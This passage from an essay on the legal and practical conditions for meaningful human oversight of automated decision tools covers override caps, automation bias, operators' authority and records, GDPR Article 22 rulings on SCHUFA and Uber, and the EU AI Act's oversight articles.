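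Managers may have had a sensible reason for the cap, since overrides can add more errors than they remove. If a clerk corrects 10 of the 15 errors but also wrongly rejects 17 of the 285 correct recommendations, the total rises from 15 errors to 22. Green's evidence suggests that this is a real danger. But a cap blocks good overrides as well as bad ones. Having a second person check a sample of overrides would be better.

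How often a clerk agrees with the tool is also a poor measure of performance. *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), a report by the EU institutions' data protection supervisor (EDPS), cites an audit of VioGén, a Spanish program that assesses the risk of domestic violence, which found that police followed its recommendation in 95% of cases. In the benefits example, if there were no cap, the perfect clerk would agree with the tool 95% of the time, but so would a clerk who rejected 15 cases at random.

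Airports test screeners with software that adds fictional threats to X-ray images at unpredictable moments, and screeners find out immediately whether they missed one. An agency could similarly plant known errors among a clerk's cases, as long as the errors did not affect anyone's payments.

### What the job has to include

The legal tests for excusing an operator can be turned into requirements for the job:

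- *Authority:* the operator can refuse any output before it takes effect.
- *Knowledge:* the operator knows how often and where the tool goes wrong, can see the reasons for an output, and has time to check it.
- *Manifest illegality:* a written list names outputs that must stop the process.
- *Coercion:* nobody loses pay, shifts or promotion for overriding the tool in good faith.
- *Records:* the deployer keeps a record of who set the thresholds, caseloads and quotas.

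The last of these does less for the operator's own defence than for anyone trying to establish who else was at fault.

#### Authority

A formal right to refuse is not enough if managers discourage people from using it. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three categories, which determined how much help they received. Advisers could officially override it, but the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) reports that some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from their own superiors.

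The number of options on the screen can also be misleading. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) asked 274 people to supervise a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. Each time, the screen showed six possible actions, but for some participants an AI had disabled all except four, two or one. Participants could also reject every action, but did so in fewer than 2% of decisions, probably because doing nothing would not have saved the drone. In the last emergency, the drone crashed whatever they chose.

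Participants with only one available action felt much less responsible for the crash than those with more. They did not hold the AI's developer any more responsible, so some of the responsibility seemed to disappear. Participants with two options felt about as responsible as those with six. A deployer could exploit this by offering one sensible action and one absurd one, which would make the operator feel responsible without giving them a real choice.

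The experiment also raises doubts about the value of human review, because the AI never removed the right answer and participants performed better only when it left them no choice. If a tool is that reliable, the deployer should let it act alone and take responsibility for the results, as the makers of self-driving cars must do in Britain. A person who can only approve the AI's choice adds nothing to the decision but can still be blamed for it.

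#### Knowledge

Operators need to know the tool's error rate for different kinds of cases, because an average can hide a group it works badly for. The EDPS also recommends showing operators examples of the tool's failures during training, and research suggests that this reduces automation bias. Where there is time, operators can record their own view before they see the tool's output, which makes them think and leaves evidence if the tool then misleads them.

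Giving reasons for an output can backfire. In a 2021 experiment with 220 clinicians, also described by the EDPS, wrong recommendations for antidepressants did more damage when they came with easily understood explanations. Explaining the tool's weaknesses may help more. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) compared parole decisions that people made without an AI, with an AI, and with an AI accompanied by explanations about its fairness. It found that the explanations made decisions fairer.

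None of this helps an operator who has no time to use it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) offers deployers a template for planning oversight and fills it in for a tool that evaluates job interviews. One risk it lists is that there will be so many applicants and so little time for review that nobody will notice the tool is unsuitable.

#### Outputs that must stop the process

A deployer can help operators recognise obviously unlawful acts under pressure by listing in advance the outputs that nobody may approve. For face recognition, the list could include any search that returns two different names for the same person, as Mobile Fortify did in Oregon. For targeting, it could include any building that nobody has checked against recent images, a rule that might have saved the school in Minab. Software can catch some of these cases, for example by sending a benefits claim to a person when two income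 records conflict.

A list of outputs that operators must refuse makes refusing easier, because an operator can point to a rule instead of arguing with a manager. It also leaves no excuse for an operator who approves a listed output. But operators may assume that everything not on the list is safe, so the list should be a minimum, and operators should still have a duty to refuse other obviously unlawful outputs.

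#### Penalties

Employers can discourage overrides without mentioning them. Between 2016 and 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme compared welfare recipients' declared income with tax data and sent debt notices when the figures differed. Staff were supposed to check the notices, but according to the EDPS, many did not check them properly because their performance targets rewarded volume over accuracy. The targets had to change, since careful checks made employees look slow. A rule against punishing overrides would not have helped them much.

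Protection for good-faith overrides should not cover a clerk who rejects cases out of prejudice or to go home early. The fairest test for both approvals and overrides is whether the operator had a reason based on the information available. If managers ask for a written reason only when an operator disagrees with the tool, agreeing becomes easier.

#### Records

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a condition called tracing, which requires that a system's behaviour can be traced to a person who understood it and could influence it. A log that contains only a clerk's name and the time of each click does not meet this condition and can mislead a court. If it shows that the clerk spent 20 seconds on a case, the clerk looks careless unless the log also shows the caseload and who set it.

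The EDPS similarly says that if a controller misses an alarm, investigators should ask why the system produced more alarms than anyone could handle, not just why the controller failed to respond. It also describes proposals by the researcher Laux to rotate overseers so that they do not grow too close to the organisation, and to require organisations to publish tests of how well their oversight works.

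### What the law already requires

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people the right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. Green argued that an organisation might avoid this rule by having someone glance at each decision. Two court rulings in 2023 made that harder.

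A case before the EU's Court of Justice concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA gave them a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied scores and that lenders made the decisions. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the applicant might have been unable to get an explanation from either company, because the agency would deny having decided anything and the lender would not know how the score was calculated. The ruling thus prevents one way for organisations to shift responsibility to each other.

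The other case concerned drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated for alleged fraud. Uber said employees had reviewed the decisions, but the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that the reviews were "not… much more than a purely symbolic act" (quoted by the barristers' chambers Fountain Court, 2023). The court therefore treated the decisions as solely automated. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, it held that Uber had wrongly refused to give three of the four drivers information about the decisions.

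Uber did not fully comply. In October 2023, a court ordered it to pay the drivers €584,000, plus €4,000 for each further day of delay, as Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands* (2023) reports. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, links Article 22 to an €825 million fine on Uber.

The Dutch court treated the decisions as Uber's automated decisions because the employees' symbolic reviews had made no real difference. It did not blame the employees. Criminal courts could likewise treat an operator's purely formal approval as a reason to look more closely at the deployer, rather than assume that the operator was in control.

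Britain has had a similar test in its legislation since 5 February 2026. A decision counts as solely automated if it involves "no meaningful human involvement". Chambers and Partners explains that, for involvement to be meaningful, a person must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect and have the authority to change it. But the same reform made it easier to automate decisions. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes it as a move from a ban with exceptions to permission with safeguards. Under these safeguards, people can ask for information, give their side, obtain human intervention and contest the decision.

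Under this test, the agency in the benefits example could hardly claim meaningful involvement in the 240 cases that nobody read, or in a case that the clerk knew was wrong but could not reject because of the cap. The agency would have to treat these as automated decisions and provide the safeguards.

Many organisations seem to fall short of the British test. The ICO, the data protection regulator, looked at how more than 30 employers use automated tools in recruitment and found, according to A&O Shearman's summary, that they often rely on the tools without effective human oversight. The ICO published draft guidance on the new rules in March 2026, but in mid-November its *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described the ICO's guidance on AI and automated decisions as "forthcoming".

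The EU's AI Act comes closest to describing the operator's job. Article 14 requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse an output "in any particular situation", and stop the system. Article 26 requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need.

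A 2% cap on overrides would be hard to reconcile with these articles. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) adds that overseers must protect fundamental rights as well as catch inaccurate outputs. When overseeing a recruitment tool, for example, they would have to consider EU discrimination law even if the tool met its maker's own statistical definition of fairness.

However, neither article expressly protects an operator from a penalty for overriding the system. Deployers must keep a system's logs for at least six months, but the act does not require those logs to show who set a quota. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces, the logs must name the people who verified a match, which makes the operator easier to identify than a manager who allowed only half a minute for the check.

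The two articles also do not apply yet. Under a 2026 amendment, the rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment and access to benefits will apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). The rules were delayed partly because the technical standards were not ready. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the act demands too much of high-risk systems and criticizes the amendment for merely buying time. The act excludes systems used only for military purposes, so it will not help an analyst who approves targets.

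### Would a wider excuse abandon the victims?

If the law excuses the clerk with 300 cases, the woman who lost her benefit may hear that the clerk is innocent, that the manager was keeping to a budget, and that the software company's contract excludes liability. Blaming the clerk would at least make somebody answer for what happened to her.

But blaming the clerk does little for the claimant. The clerk probably cannot afford to compensate her, and the cap will still be there for the next claimant. Even if the clerk had an excuse, the claimant could still have the decision reversed and claim the money from the agency.

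Some regulators and scholars already consider the responsibility of organisations first. Hodge (2026), in *Companies responsible for decisions made by 'autonomous' AI, says ICO*, reports that the British regulator has warned companies that they remain responsible for protecting personal data even when their AI systems act autonomously. *Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025) reviews research arguing that a system that is hard to oversee could count as a defective product, which might give victims a claim against its maker. The operator's excuse would not defeat that claim.

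The objection is more serious in criminal law because there may be nobody a court can convict, as with the analyst's 200 approvals. A fine for an organisation may also mean little to parents whose child has died, who may want a person to explain what happened and accept responsibility.

It would be better to require an agency to name a responsible person before it uses the tool than to excuse the operator only if somebody else has accepted responsibility in advance, as in the British scheme for self-driving cars. Excusing the operator only on that condition would protect victims, but it would be unfair to a clerk whose agency had failed to name anyone. If an agency cannot show that its operator had the time, information and authority to refuse, a civil court could presume that the agency was at fault.

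A criminal court should not presume a manager's guilt. It would still need proof of what the manager knew, and good records would make that proof easier to find. A manager who received a report that the cap was forcing clerks to approve wrong cases, and kept the cap, could no longer claim to have known only an average error rate.

Some victims would still have nobody to blame, because even a good tool and a careful operator with enough time will make mistakes. Punishing the operator for those mistakes would be unjust, and proving the deployer's fault would be impossible. A fund that compensates these victims without proof of fault would help them more than trying to find someone to blame.
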